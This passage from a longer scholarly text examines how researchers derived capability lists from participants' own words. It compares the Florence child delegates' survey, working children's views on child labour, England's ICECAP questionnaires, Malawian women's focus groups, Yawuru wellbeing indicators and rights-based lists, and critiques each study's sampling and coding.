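The word "opportunities" is closer to the idea of a capability than Clark's "things", which Robeyns thought had steered people towards commodities.

The second question was meant to help children separate their own lives from their views about children in general. A boy who had never been to school could first say that school had played no part in his life, and then say that every child should have it. Biggeri and colleagues treated the second question as preparation for the third, and report figures only for the third. Comparing the answers to both might have shown whether children who had lacked an opportunity valued it less, as one would expect if they had adapted to its absence.

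The table gives the results for the other three questions, starting with the capabilities that most children named.

| Capability | Named it unprompted (%) | Rated it important or very important for children (%) | Chose it among the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 89.4 | 98.1 | 73.1 |
| Love and care | 48.1 | 97.1 | 51.9 |
| Leisure activities | 34.6 | 98.1 | 24.0 |
| Life and physical health | 29.8 | 97.1 | 34.6 |
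| Bodily integrity and safety | 17.3 | 93.3 | 5.8 |
| Participation and information | 13.5 | 98.1 | 18.3 |
| Shelter and environment | 13.5 | 95.2 | 13.5 |
| Respect | 12.5 | 95.2 | 11.5 |
| Freedom from exploitation | 11.5 | 99.0 | 25.0 |
| Time autonomy and projects | 11.5 | 95.2 | 9.6 |
| Social relations | 8.7 | 92.3 | 3.8 |
| Mental well-being | 5.8 | 97.1 | 9.6 |
| Religion and identity | 3.8 | 81.7 | 2.9 |
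| Mobility | 3.8 | 88.5 | 0.0 |

### Why almost everyone approved of mobility

Only four of the 104 children named mobility themselves. When it was mentioned to them, 92 rated it important or very important, but none of them then put it in their top three. These answers are consistent, because the children were answering three different questions.

The first question required children to think of something and say it. They named about three of the fourteen categories on average. A girl who said "school, a family that loves me and time to play" had given a full answer, even though she would have been miserable if she could never leave the house. Being able to get around is also easy to take for granted.

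The rating question is much less demanding because, as with Clark's ratings, a child can approve of every item without giving up any. It is also hard for her to tell an adult interviewer that respect or health is unimportant for children. The ratings therefore all fall between 82 and 99 per cent, so it is hard to infer priorities from them. The share who chose "very important" is more informative, since it ranges from 92 per cent for education to 41 per cent for social relations and 33 per cent for religion and identity.

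The open question has a weakness too, because children may not name everything they value. Six children named mental well-being, but 83 per cent called it very important when they heard it. Few teenagers would come up with the phrase themselves, though most know what it is like to be miserable. A survey with only the open question would have put mental well-being near the bottom of the list.

Hearing the list also changed the children's priorities. Freedom from exploitation rose from 11.5 to 25 per cent between the first question and the last, although the last allowed only three choices. Bodily integrity and safety fell from 17.3 to 5.8 per cent. Education came first and love and care second both times, which is the survey's firmest result, at least for these children.

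### Rich and poor countries

Biggeri and colleagues say that children's points of view did not seem to differ across cultural and economic divides, since every group named the same categories, except for mobility, which only the older children named. They describe the differences in the top-three choices as small, but some were large. Twenty-one of the 55 children from developing countries put leisure in their top three, compared with four of the 49 from developed countries. Only one child from a developing country chose mental well-being, compared with nine from developed countries. Answers to the open question also differed, with 14 children from developed countries naming bodily integrity and safety, but only four from developing countries.

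The result on leisure may arise because children who have worked long hours miss having time to play. Among delegates who had worked, 29 per cent chose leisure, compared with 18 per cent of the others. This fits the explanation, but the gap is smaller than the one between countries. All these things mattered to the children, but they disagreed about which mattered most. A charity with money for either a playground or a counsellor would need to know about that disagreement.

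### Fourteen categories prepared in advance

Biggeri had drawn up the fourteen categories before the congress, following Robeyns' criteria. He used Nussbaum's list, Robeyns' list for studying gender inequality, and publications on children by United Nations agencies. He also linked each item to articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Twelve of the fourteen are items from Robeyns' list with minor changes. He left out her items on domestic work and paid work, and added two: love and care, and freedom from exploitation.

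When a child answered the open question, the interviewer marked the category that the answer fitted, or wrote the answer at the end of the list if it fitted none. About 20 children gave answers that the interviewers could not place, which produced at least four possible new categories. During the analysis, the team merged all of these into the original fourteen. "National identity", for example, went under religion and identity.

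This is reasonable for national identity, though only four children count as having named religion or identity, and if any of them meant their nationality, fewer than four named religion. The overall result is less satisfactory, because roughly a fifth of the children said something that trained interviewers did not recognize as belonging to the list, yet the final list has the same fourteen headings as before.

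The team had also decided in advance that a capability would pass if at least one delegate named it without prompting and a majority rated it important or very important. Setting the rule beforehand was good practice because it prevented the team from choosing one to suit the results. But the rule was very easy to satisfy. The children's answers matched the categories more than 300 times in total, so a broad heading was unlikely to get no mentions, and the lowest rating was 82 per cent.

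| Share of children who must name a capability | Capabilities that pass |
|---|---|
| At least one child (the actual rule) | All fourteen |
| At least 10 per cent | Ten: all except social relations, mental well-being, religion and identity, and mobility |
| At least 25 per cent | Four: education, love and care, leisure, and life and physical health |

A stricter rule would not necessarily be better, since it would have removed mental well-being, which most of the children thought very important. But the actual rule made it much easier to keep the researchers' items than to add new ones. The researchers asked every child to rate the items on the prepared list, but apparently asked only the child who had suggested a new item to rate it, so it is hard to see how a new item could have won a majority of the delegates.

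So the survey is good evidence that these children accepted the prepared list, but weaker evidence that they would have come up with the same items themselves, except for the few that many of them named.

### Delegates from a campaign

The delegates were an unusual group of children, and most of them could be expected to name education. They had come through a year of national and regional consultations, and all were involved in the campaign to end child labour and provide good education for all. Global March summed up their demands as a world free of child labour, achieved through education for everyone and policies against poverty. Most of the former labourers had benefited from schooling or training in rehabilitation centres or local organizations. The delegates gave their interviews between meetings on these subjects, and each interview included questions on education before the open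 question.

Biggeri and colleagues accept that the delegates did not represent the world's children. They argue that children who had been workers and activists, and were elected by other children, could understand better than adults what children want. This argument has some merit, because a delegate who has left a carpet factory for school knows both ways of life, which is close to what Nussbaum requires for an informed desire. But activists also have a position to defend, and 43 per cent of these delegates had never worked.

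Some of the children with the most relevant experience never reached Florence. In their final declaration, the delegates said that Italy had refused visas to other children because it considered them a security risk, and that these children came from regions where child labour was most common. The team interviewed nearly all the delegates who arrived, so the gap in the sample comes from who attended. The delegates also included no children under 11.

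### Paid work in the focus group

On the last day of the congress, the team held a discussion with eight delegates: three from Nepal, three from India and two from Pakistan. They were 13 to 16 years old, and all but one had been child labourers. The group considered how relevant each capability was at different ages, from under six to 17, and how much choice children had at each age.

They considered mobility barely relevant for children under 11 but very relevant for those aged 15 to 17. They also thought the youngest children had no choice about religion, how to spend their time, or where to go. Comim, Ballet and colleagues (2011) point out in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on children and capabilities, that what a child can do typically depends even more on her parents' capabilities than on her own characteristics or her society. This makes the idea of a capability harder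 to apply to children. An adult can turn down an opportunity, but parents make a seven-year-old go to school partly so that she will have more choices later.

During the discussion, one girl suggested adding paid work, which the group defined as being able to work in the labour market. Not everyone liked the idea. The group eventually judged paid work slightly relevant for 15- to 17-year-olds and not relevant for younger children.

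Biggeri and colleagues ask whether children from a different background would also have valued paid work. They answer that, according to the survey, such children would not, because none of the delegates named work in reply to the open question. But the survey covered the same delegates, so it can't show what children from another background would say. A boy who sells fruit to support his mother and has never met a campaigner might answer differently.

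The wording of the question also matters here, because asking what opportunities a child *should* have invites children to describe an ideal childhood. Some of the children said that work was unacceptable in an ideal situation, at least under the age of 15, but could be important when a family needed the money. Some delegates were still working to pay for their own education.

The prepared list had also partly settled the matter by replacing Robeyns' item on paid work with one on freedom from exploitation. Delegates who had worked were less likely than the others to put freedom from exploitation in their top three (17 per cent against 36 per cent), although they were slightly more likely to name it unprompted. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that former child workers all give priority to protection from work.

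### What working children said elsewhere

After no working children attended a global conference on child labour in Brazil in 2013, several children's charities set out to collect their views. *It's Time to Talk!* (O'Kane, Barros and Meslaoui, 2018) reports what 1,822 children aged 5 to 18 said in 36 countries between April 2016 and May 2017. Most took part in small group discussions and activities, and all answered a questionnaire about family, work and schooling. Three-quarters were studying, and 22 per cent worked full-time.

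The children's most common reason for working was to help their parents or other relatives, followed by poverty and family difficulties. Others wanted money of their own, and some worked so that they could stay at school. They also mentioned enjoyment and learning skills.

The children said they liked earning an income, learning skills, feeling proud and responsible, and being with family and friends. They disliked violence, injuries, exhaustion, late or low pay, and having too little time for school. Girls were especially worried about sexual harassment at work and on the way there.

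The groups then discussed which kinds of work children could do.

| | Work the children thought they could do | Work they thought they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Housework, gardening, helping in a shop | Mining, construction, carrying heavy loads |
| Typical reasons | It is light, safe and near home, and leaves time for school, rest and play | It is dangerous, too heavy, illegal or exploitative, or harms their studies |

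They disagreed about some jobs, such as collecting wood, which girls in particular thought could expose them to harassment.

Like the Florence delegates, the working children cared about education and rejected exploitation, so the two groups' answers were closer than a simple dispute for or against child labour would suggest. The main difference is that many of the working children wanted decent conditions in their jobs, while the delegates were attending a congress that aimed to end child labour. A few children who had already left school thought work was more useful to them than education, a view that would have been difficult to express at the congress.

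The consultation can't show whether children value paid work as a capability, though. It asked working children about their work, so they didn't raise the subject themselves. The sample also included activists, since 19 per cent of the children belonged to associations of working children and 43 per cent had regular contact with charities. Just over a quarter said they had no say in decisions about their work, and another 18.5 per cent said they had very little. For these children, work is a functioning that somebody else has largely chosen. A capability would have to include a real chance to refuse, so "being able to do light, fairly paid work without giving up school" would be a better item than "paid work".

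### Children and parents in England

Later researchers have tried starting without a list. For *The development of a capability wellbeing measure in economic evaluation for children* (2024), Husbands, Mitchell and colleagues interviewed 14 parents and 19 children aged 11 to 15 in England. They wanted a short questionnaire for judging whether children's health and care services were worth their cost.

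The researchers asked each child to write important things on sticky notes and place them around a photograph or drawing of themselves, with the most important closest. The interviewer then asked why each thing mattered. The exercise gave the children some control over the conversation, and the "why" question served the same purpose as in Clark's survey. One child wrote "food and water", which the researchers classed under physical safety.

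The researchers arrived at eight capabilities: having fun, learning and trying new things, being close to family and friends, feeling emotionally supported, doing well at things that matter to the child, being free to choose and to be oneself, being physically safe, and having aspirations. Unlike the team in Florence, they let the children's answers change the categories. They had planned to treat identity and choice separately, but merged them when children in a second round of interviews couldn't tell the two apart. One 15-year-old said that making the choices you want to make is the same as being you. The researchers also considered merging emotional and physical safety, but kept them separate after another 15-year-old explained that you could have a roof, food and water and still be on your own.

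All 19 children talked about fun, and they also valued learning and trying new things. The parents raised neither. They spoke about love, stability, confidence and future prospects, and when they discussed friendship, they tended to add that it would help the child develop. The parents may still think fun is important, just as the children in Florence may have thought mobility was important. But a questionnaire based on the parents' interviews alone could have left out two of the eight capabilities.

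Nineteen interviews are enough to find things that a prepared list might miss, but too few to show how common each view is. Parents sat in on some of the interviews, and a 13-year-old whose mother is in the room may not say much about wanting freedom or privacy. Few of the parents came from the most deprived areas.

### Poverty and hope for the future

The last item on the English children's list, aspiration, is the ability to think positively about the future. The Florence list of fourteen capabilities has no separate heading for it. Nussbaum's capability of practical reason includes planning one's life, but a person can be able to plan without thinking positively about the future.

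For *How girls and young women conceptualise wellbeing in conflict affected Myanmar*, Pearson (2025) worked with four young women as fellow researchers and held 12 focus groups with 73 girls and young women. The participants prioritised education, agency, hope and happiness, and the conflict and gender inequality were undermining all four.

*Evolving Capabilities and Multiple Dimensions of Poverty Identified by Children* (Delahaye and Dubath, 2025) examines how poverty affects young people's hopes in Switzerland. Between 2021 and 2025, the research team worked with 350 people aged 4 to 25, whom they met through organizations such as those that distribute food to poor families. The participants staged photographs about poverty and discussed them. They then played a board game in which they debated which capabilities, called "superpowers" in the game, mattered most.

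Young co-researchers helped to group the results into five dimensions of poverty: material deprivation, restricted opportunities, a weakened family, limited social relationships, and obstacles to taking part as a citizen. The photographs show how these dimensions connect. In one, a boy is ashamed to admit that he has no money, so he turns down a trip to the cinema by saying he is busy. He lacks what Sen calls the ability to appear in public without shame, and he also risks losing his friends.

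Others described children who cook, clean and look after younger siblings because their parents are exhausted. Some teenage girls thought this was fair, since their parents helped them too, but the work left less time for school and play. Biggeri's list has no item for this kind of work, because he dropped Robeyns' item on domestic work and care.

The younger children generally trusted adults and public services to help. Young adults in emergency accommodation were much more bitter, and some had nearly stopped expecting anything better. Delahaye and Dubath conclude that the capability to aspire declines with age. Their evidence is suggestive, but it compares children with older people instead of following the same people over time. A 20-year-old in emergency accommodation may have had a harder life than most of the study's eight-year-olds will have. If the decline is real, asking only young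 adults what they value would miss hopes they had when younger.

### Sixteen domains in Nepal

A recent survey shows how hard it can be to tell who chose the items on a "children's list". Thapa and Basnet (2026) surveyed 380 pupils from grades 1 to 10 in 13 schools in Bhojpur, a hilly municipality in eastern Nepal. They used 16 domains of well-being, which they say came from earlier focus groups with children.

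Several definitions are almost word for word Nussbaum's. Physical health is "being able to live to the end of a human life of normal length", and another domain involves forming a conception of the good. Other wording, including protection from "economic and non-economic exploitation", comes from Robeyns or the Florence list. Pupils in Bhojpur may well have talked about health, planning and unfair treatment, but probably not in these words. The definitions alone don't show whether a focus group filled in headings that the researchers already had or the researchers translated the children's own ideas into familiar terms.

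Biggeri and colleagues called their list non-definitive and hoped for further work. When later researchers reuse its wording, the resemblance between the lists isn't new evidence that children everywhere value the same things.

The survey is more useful for finding out what the schools lack. The researchers combined some of the domains, chose one or more school resources to represent each, and asked pupils how available, satisfactory and important these were. Pupils rated importance higher than availability or satisfaction in every domain. Facilities for disabled pupils had the lowest scores for availability and satisfaction. Pupils from marginalized castes and ethnic groups were less satisfied in many domains, even where they reported similar resources, a difference that a list of school equipment would not show.

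The choice of resources makes some of these results hard to interpret. The only resource for mental well-being was a procedure for making complaints, and the only one for aspiration was a scholarship. Thapa and Basnet report that the pupils value mental well-being highly and don't get enough of it, but the pupils had rated whether their school should have somewhere to complain.

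## Later lists from Britain, Israel, Malawi and Aboriginal Australia

In Bhojpur it was hard to tell which ideas came from the pupils and which came from lists the researchers already knew. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by asking people what matters in their lives before showing them any list. The interviews behind two British questionnaires worked this way, as did studies with women in rural Malawi and with the Yawuru, an Aboriginal people of Western Australia. Others began with a list and asked people what they would change or put first. They include two philosophers who interviewed people in Britain and Israel, and a team that drew up a list for Britain's equality commission.

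Researchers who ask people what they value without giving them a list still influence the result, because they have to code the answers. The studies in England and Malawi coded theirs very differently, so it is hard to tell how much respondents in the two countries disagreed.

### Forty older people in Britain

Health economists usually measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long patients live with how healthy they are. This measure suits a hip operation better than a lunch club. An old man who joins the club may make friends and look forward to the weekly lunch without becoming any healthier, and quality-adjusted life years don't include those benefits.

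Grewal, Lewis and colleagues (2006), in *Developing attributes for a generic quality of life measure for older people*, looked for a measure of quality of life itself, rather than of health and other things that influence it. The result was a questionnaire called ICECAP ("index of capability"). According to Coast, Peters and colleagues (2008), in *An assessment of the construct validity of the descriptive system*, it came from in-depth interviews with 40 older people and has five items: attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control.

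The researchers had not set out to study capabilities, but they found that older people's lives were limited by a reduced ability to pursue these five things. A widow with bad knees, for example, may care about her friends as much as ever but be unable to climb the stairs to their flats. This finding led the team to Sen's work. It modestly supports his emphasis on abilities, since the team wasn't looking for it, but it doesn't support any particular list of them.

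### Thirty-six adults in England

Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast (2011), in *Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults*, repeated the exercise for adults of all ages. Their questionnaire is called ICECAP-A, and the one for older people is now called ICECAP-O.

The researchers wrote to 800 randomly selected people in four electoral wards, ranging from a deprived inner-city area to an affluent suburb. Only 63 offered to take part. The team interviewed 36 people, chosen to vary in age, sex, health and ethnicity. Too few young people had volunteered, so the team found three more through personal contacts, all friends of one informant. Because the team used the electoral register, they probably missed most people in prisons and care homes. People who agree to talk to a stranger about their lives for an hour may also be less isolated than those who don't reply.

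Most interviews took place in the informant's home, with nobody else present. The interviewer began with simple questions about family, work and health, then asked what the person enjoyed, disliked and would like to change. He had a list of topics, such as religion, money and education, but raised them late in the conversation and only if they hadn't come up. Alkire's facilitators in Pakistan used their headings in much the same way. The informants didn't see the interviewer's list or rate anything on it.

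The team coded the early interviews by topic, such as work, and later coded by what the topics did for people. A 78-year-old woman who had been forced to give up work when her health broke down said she now lived with uncertainty. Her answer would have gone under health if coded by topic, but the team put it under stability, together with other people's remarks about crime, unemployment and the comfort of religion.

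| Item | Wording in the questionnaire | What informants talked about |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Feeling settled and secure | Continuity, stress, the threat of illness or losing a job |
| Attachment | Love, friendship and support | Being close to people, having someone to call on |
| Autonomy | Being independent | Privacy, making one's own decisions, not being a "liability" |
| Achievement | Achievement and progress | Promotion, reaching goals, recognition from others |
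| Enjoyment | Enjoyment and pleasure | Quiet pleasures, fun, pets, the countryside |

Health, work and money have no items of their own, although informants often mentioned them. Al-Janabi and colleagues treat them as influences on the five things that ultimately matter. This avoids counting the same harm twice, which could happen if a questionnaire asked about both a patient's arthritis and the independence she lost because of it. Robeyns' criterion of non-reduction has the same purpose.

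The list is also short because economists wanted to work out how much people value each item compared with the others, and their methods can handle only a few items. Five items with four possible answers each already produce 1,024 combinations. The length of the list therefore doesn't mean that English adults value only five things.

### Testing the words

The researchers then interviewed 18 of the 36 people again to find wording that everyone would understand. "Stability" made people think of being mentally unstable, so the researchers changed it to "feeling settled and secure". Interviewees called "affection" trivial or random. "Support, love and friendship" made them think too much about charities and state benefits, but moving "support" to the end solved this problem.

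The team also had to revise the answer options. "Some" could mean more than half or less than half, depending on the reader, and people found it odd to speak of a "moderate" amount of love. The team settled on phrases such as "quite a lot" and "a little".

Checks like these could have shown whether Clark's respondents took "things" to mean goods. In England, informants could correct the researchers' wording in the second interviews, though the five headings had already been decided.

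The questionnaire asks about capabilities, with answers such as "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support". This differs from asking how much support people get. One man of 62, for example, liked having friends nearby in case he needed them, but wasn't sure he would ever ask for help. It is unclear whether most people notice the word "can". Al-Janabi and colleagues planned further interviews, in which people would think aloud as they filled in the form, to find out whether they considered what they could have or only what they had.

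### Why a just world was left out

When asked towards the end of the interviews if anything important was missing, several people talked about the wider world. A 55-year-old woman brought up the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay and insisted that everyone must have a trial, whatever they had done. Others mentioned the values and behaviour of people around them.

The researchers considered adding an item on living in a just world but left it out for two reasons. A new drug or surgical device is unlikely to make the world more just, so the item would provide no information about most treatments. The item might also be "too important". If people cared about justice more than all the other items together, the economists' methods could not put a value on it.

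The first reason is sensible for a questionnaire about health and social care. The second is a limitation of the method, and a strange reason to leave something off a list of what people value. The team also thought these answers concerned what Sen calls agency, which covers goals people have reason to pursue even when they gain nothing themselves. For example, the 55-year-old woman's concern about Guantanamo was presumably not for her own safety.

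Al-Janabi and colleagues disclose the omission, as Robeyns' criteria require, and say that other work will take up the findings. But someone who reads only the questionnaire could easily miss it. A council that used ICECAP-A to evaluate a police reform or a legal advice centre would have no question on the subject that mattered most.

### Fifteen discussions in rural Malawi

Greco, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues (2015), in *What is a good life?*, wanted to evaluate a programme of women's groups in Mchinji, a farming district in central Malawi. The groups discuss problems of pregnancy and childbirth and work out local solutions. In a trial, they had reduced maternal deaths by an estimated 74 per cent and newborn deaths by an estimated 41 per cent. Greco and colleagues expected the groups to have changed other parts of women's lives too, and needed a way to measure those changes.

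Starting in October 2009, the researchers held 15 discussions with 129 women. They picked areas at random, then invited women at random from records of births in the previous year. Nine in ten participants were married, and nine in ten lived under a thatched roof. The researchers had planned a sixteenth discussion but cancelled it because they were no longer hearing anything new.

Clark had avoided groups because of the risk from powerful members, but Greco and colleagues chose them because some women might be reluctant to be interviewed alone or feel they had little to say. Their choice seems reasonable here, since the participants were all mothers from the same area and their husbands did not take part.

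The moderator asked, in the women's own language, what "a good life" meant to them. She then asked what makes life good or bad, and which opportunities, freedoms and choices they valued. When someone mentioned a decent house, the moderator asked what made a house decent and why it mattered. At the end, she invited the group to agree on what they had discussed. The researchers later sorted the answers into 26 items under six headings.

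| Heading | Items |
|---|---|
| Physical strength | Doing physical work; having enough food; avoiding diseases; spacing births |
| Inner well-being | Peace of mind; control over personal matters; freedom from oppression; living without shame; knowledge; good conduct |
| Household well-being | Freedom from domestic violence; control over money; a decent house; taking care of children and husband; educating the children |
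| Community relations | Feeling safe in the village; joining groups; avoiding exclusion and discrimination; being respected; access to services |
| Economic security | Owning assets; business opportunities; having safety nets; coping with shocks |
| Happiness | Being satisfied with life; being happy |

### Good conduct and other people's behaviour

The women started with food, money, housing and health, much as Clark's respondents had, but went on to less tangible things. Every group talked about *mtendere*, or peace of mind. The women also valued *ufulu*, a Chichewa word that means both "freedom" and "right", and gave examples such as being able to go to a funeral without asking a husband's permission.

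Health mattered to them largely because farming requires strength. One woman asked how a weak person could cultivate. They valued cleanliness because it prevented illness and let a woman go out without embarrassment. A participant with few clothes said she might have to wash them before she appeared in public, which is very close to the example Sen took from Adam Smith.

The most distinctive item is good conduct, or *khalidwe*, which means living virtuously and within the village's norms, for instance by working hard and not stealing or gossiping. One participant said that "having good conduct is more important than being healthy". The women had practical reasons for valuing it, because neighbours will take a respected woman to hospital when she falls ill. It fits awkwardly in a list of capabilities because it consists partly of doing what other people expect.

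The women also judged their own lives by how their families were doing, and didn't consider themselves well off if their children or husbands were not. This makes the item on taking care of children and husband hard to interpret. The women saw this care as part of being a respectable wife and mother, but they also expected violence if they failed at it. A woman who cares for her husband because she fears him has a duty, but it is doubtful whether she has a capability. The participants still condemned the violence and said that everybody deserves respect.

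The choice of participants probably affected the list. All of them had recently given birth, so children and the spacing of births unsurprisingly came up often. Sixty per cent had attended a women's group, and 29 per cent had been to the groups the researchers wanted to evaluate, where maternal health was the main subject. They may have learned there to talk about family planning as part of a good life. If so, the list would partly reflect what the programme had taught them, though their answers could still be sincere and well informed. Men, older women and women without children might have produced a different list.

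*Setting the Weights* (Greco, 2016) describes how the project then turned the list into a single Women's Capabilities Index. The project measured the capabilities in a household survey of 345 women.

### How coding separates England from Malawi

The English list has five abstract items and the Malawian one has 26, many of them concrete. Greco and colleagues notice that food is missing from the English list and suggest that people in a rich country take it for granted. They are probably right up to a point, but the English informants did talk about money, housing and health. The researchers on the English study removed these from the list because they treated them as influences on a good life rather than components of it. Greco and colleagues found it impossible to separate the two, so they kept both.

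If the two teams had exchanged transcripts, their lists might have looked much less like a contrast between a rich country and a poor one. The English team might have put Malawian women's remarks about food stores, livestock and helpful neighbours under stability, since all of these protect a family against a bad year. Greco and colleagues might have listed secure work, owning a home and good health as separate items for the English participants.

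Achievement is a smaller example of the same thing. Greco and colleagues write that the English item on achievement and progress has no counterpart in Malawi, but they also report that the women aimed for a sense of achievement and wanted to "prosper", meaning to develop as a person. They put these remarks under happiness.

Some of the differences would probably remain however the answers were coded. Al-Janabi and colleagues report nothing that resembles the Malawian idea of good conduct, and the English informants' wish for privacy has no obvious equivalent in Mchinji. But nobody can measure how much two communities disagree by comparing their finished lists. It would help if researchers published the answers after removing repetitions but before grouping them under headings.

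### Yawuru people choose their own indicators

The Yawuru are the traditional owners of Broome, a town on the coast of Western Australia. In 2006, Australian law recognized their native title, meaning their rights in the land under their own laws and customs. The Bankwest Curtin Economics Centre's *Community Wellbeing from the Ground Up* (2016) describes how Mandy Yap and Eunice Yu developed a survey of Yawuru well-being. Yap was a researcher at the Australian National University, and Yu, a Yawuru woman, worked for a research institute in Broome. They thought most official indicators came from Western ideas and missed what the Yawuru cared about.

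Yap and Yu started from *mabu liyan*, which roughly means good feeling or a good inner state. It covers how people feel about themselves, their family, their community and their country, the land and sea to which they belong. A 56-year-old woman said she feels pain in her belly when someone affects her *liyan*, and has to put that right before she can talk to others. A 70-year-old woman explained that bad *liyan* may start between two people and spread as their families get involved. In *Mabu liyan*, Yap and Yu found that Yawuru women and men did not all understand it in the same way.

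The researchers worked in three stages before they wrote the questionnaire.

1. They interviewed Yawuru women and men about a good life and *mabu liyan*, and turned what they heard into possible indicators.
2. Focus groups chose among the indicators. The researchers recorded which ones the women picked and which ones the men picked.
3. The researchers took the results back to the community, which discussed, changed and confirmed them.

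A committee of Yawuru women and men advised throughout the study. In England and Malawi, the researchers decided which answers belonged on the list, but in the Yawuru study the focus groups did much of the selecting. This gave Yawuru people some control over coding, the step at which most participants can no longer follow what happens to their answers.

The four examples below concern fishing and hunting, and show how a remark became a survey question.

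| What someone said | Indicator | What the survey asked |
|---|---|---|
| If you catch fish, you share it with both sides of your family | Sharing fish and kill | Whether people had shared a catch in the last month, and whether they had received one |
| Going back to country to fish makes my *liyan* feel good | Fishing and hunting | How often people had fished or hunted in the last year |
| The blood cockles have disappeared, and people feel very low about it | Eating wild food and fish caught in season | Whether people had eaten traditional food in the last year |
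| We can't get to our favourite fishing spots any more because they are blocked off | Access to fishing spots | Whether people felt able to reach their land and sea country to hunt and fish |

The question about fishing spots measures a capability, because a person can answer yes even if she stayed home all year. The question about how often people fish measures a functioning. With both answers, researchers can distinguish someone who can't reach the beach from someone who doesn't like fishing.

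The question on cockles works less well. The speaker was upset because a particular shellfish had gone, but anyone who had eaten some other wild food during the year could answer yes. The survey might therefore miss a decline in the sea's condition for years. Even when people have a say at every stage, turning a story into a yes-or-no question can lose the story's point.

### Jobs and country in Broome

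In May and June 2015, the team surveyed 156 Yawuru adults. They had hoped for 200, and most of the shortfall was among men, with 58 surveyed instead of the planned 92. Yap and Yu also warn that other interviewees might have suggested different indicators, though the focus groups included people who had not been interviewed.

Survey respondents defined "community" for themselves. Most included the Yawuru, just over half also included other Indigenous groups, and about a third included non-Indigenous people. If the questionnaire had defined the community as the Yawuru alone, many would have answered about a smaller group than the one they had in mind.

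Family was a major source of good *liyan* in the interviews, and 93 per cent of those surveyed described their connection to family as strong or very strong. From a list of pressing issues for themselves and their community, about 110 people chose jobs and 108 chose the management of country and land. Among people aged 45 and over, country tied with public safety for first place.

The concern about jobs resembles Clark's findings in South Africa. Twenty-two per cent of the Yawuru respondents were looking for work, so they had an obvious reason to mention it. An ordinary employment survey would have shown this too, but it would not have included questions about country, so it would have missed a concern that was almost as common.

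People could select as many issues as they liked, so their choices don't show which issues they would give up for others. Yap's *In pursuit of culturally relevant indicators of Indigenous wellbeing* used best-worst scaling to identify priorities. People see several items together and pick the most and the least important, then repeat this with other combinations, so even someone who approves of everything has to put something last. The ICECAP-A team planned to use the same method to value their five items. Best-worst scaling could also have helped in Florence, where nearly all the ratings were high.

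### Starting from Nussbaum's list in Britain and Israel

The British philosopher Jonathan Wolff and the Israeli political theorist Avner de-Shalit started from Nussbaum's ten capabilities. For their 2007 book *Disadvantage*, they interviewed disadvantaged people in Britain and Israel and people who provided services to them. They wanted to know which functionings mattered most, so that governments could identify who was worst off.

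They also added categories to the list, including doing good to others, living within the law, understanding the law, and being able to communicate, which includes speaking the local language. Most of these are easier to appreciate if you depend on officials. A mother who can feed her children only by hiding her earnings from the benefits office has enough food, but she cannot live honestly. An immigrant may have a legal right to a pension but be unable to read the form.

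Doing good to others is different, because it concerns what people can give. One of the Malawian women similarly wished she were wealthy so that she could help those in need. Nussbaum's item on affiliation includes concern for other people, but a list of entitlements tends to present poor people as recipients.

The interviewees ranked six of Nussbaum's headings as especially important: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; affiliation; control over one's environment; and senses, imagination and thought. Because they were shown the categories, their ranking is better evidence than their approval alone would be, as with the Florence children's top three.

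Showing people a list also makes their additions more informative, because someone who reads ten broad headings and still thinks something is missing has probably identified a real gap. This applies only to categories that the interviewees suggest themselves. When researchers add a category in advance and people accept it, the evidence is as weak as the high ratings in Florence.

### A list from human rights treaties

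Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard, social policy researchers at the London School of Economics, prepared a list for monitoring equality in Britain, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission later used. They derived a core list from international human rights treaties, then revised it after deliberation involving members of the general public and people from groups at particular risk of disadvantage.

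The list for adults has ten domains:

- life
- physical security
- health
- education
- standard of living
- productive and valued activities
- individual, family and social life
- participation, influence and voice
- identity, expression and self-respect
- legal security

Starting from treaties has two advantages for a public body. The British government has already agreed to them, so it can't easily dismiss the list as the opinion of two academics. The treaties also protect things that people might not think of in a discussion because they have never needed them. For example, few people who have never been arrested would name a fair trial as part of a good life. This list covers trials under legal security, so it includes the concern of the woman in England who insisted on them, which ICECAP-A doesn't.

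The disadvantage is that the public joined late. People who are given a list based on international law may hesitate to say that an item is unimportant or that the headings divide life up in the wrong way, and are more likely to suggest additions and better wording. This is acceptable for a body that has to monitor everyone's rights, because it shouldn't stop monitoring a right just because a workshop lost interest in it, but it would be a serious weakness for a researcher who wants to know what people value.

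### Large studies of poverty

Two much larger projects asked people about poverty. *Voices of the Poor*, which Deepa Narayan led for the World Bank in 2000, used participatory methods in many countries with people who were poor, marginalized and often barely literate. Greco and colleagues found that its headings closely matched their own, and some of the wording was the same, including "peace of mind". *Voices of the Poor* also included civil peace and lawfulness, which the Malawian women didn't mention, perhaps because Malawi had been free of armed conflict. It did not explicitly include family planning, which fits the suspicion that the subject was more prominent in Mchinji because of the women's groups there and the choice of recent mothers as participants. *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, published in 2019 by the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World and the University of Oxford,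 included people in poverty among its researchers. Teams in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, Britain and the United States identified nine dimensions, such as mistreatment by institutions and the failure of others to recognize what poor people contribute. Both projects are better evidence about what is wrong with being poor than about everything people value, because people asked about poverty have no particular reason to mention things like music or the countryside.

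### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to draw up lists from what people tell them, as in the 2025 studies with girls in Myanmar and young people in Switzerland. In January 2026, National Indigenous Times' *National study shares wellbeing perspectives of First Nations youth* described a similar project with young Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people across Australia. The young people strongly emphasised safe spaces, meaning places free from physical harm and racism, where they could be themselves. The researchers want the findings to inform a national measure of well-being for use in health, education and community services. Developing that measure may be harder than the work in Broome, because a national measure needs the same questions everywhere, and the Yawuru survey was useful partly because it asked about local matters such as access to fishing spots.

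An index can also look local even though local people did not create it. *A Capability-Based Index of Women's Well-Being in Assam, India* (2026) uses a large survey to measure four dimensions: health and hygiene, economic security, social relations, and psychological and emotional well-being. Its eleven indicators include dignity, mobility, having a voice, enough sleep and exposure to violence. On this index, 31 per cent of women in Assam are deprived in several ways, and unpaid family workers, unemployed women and women with little education are especially vulnerable.

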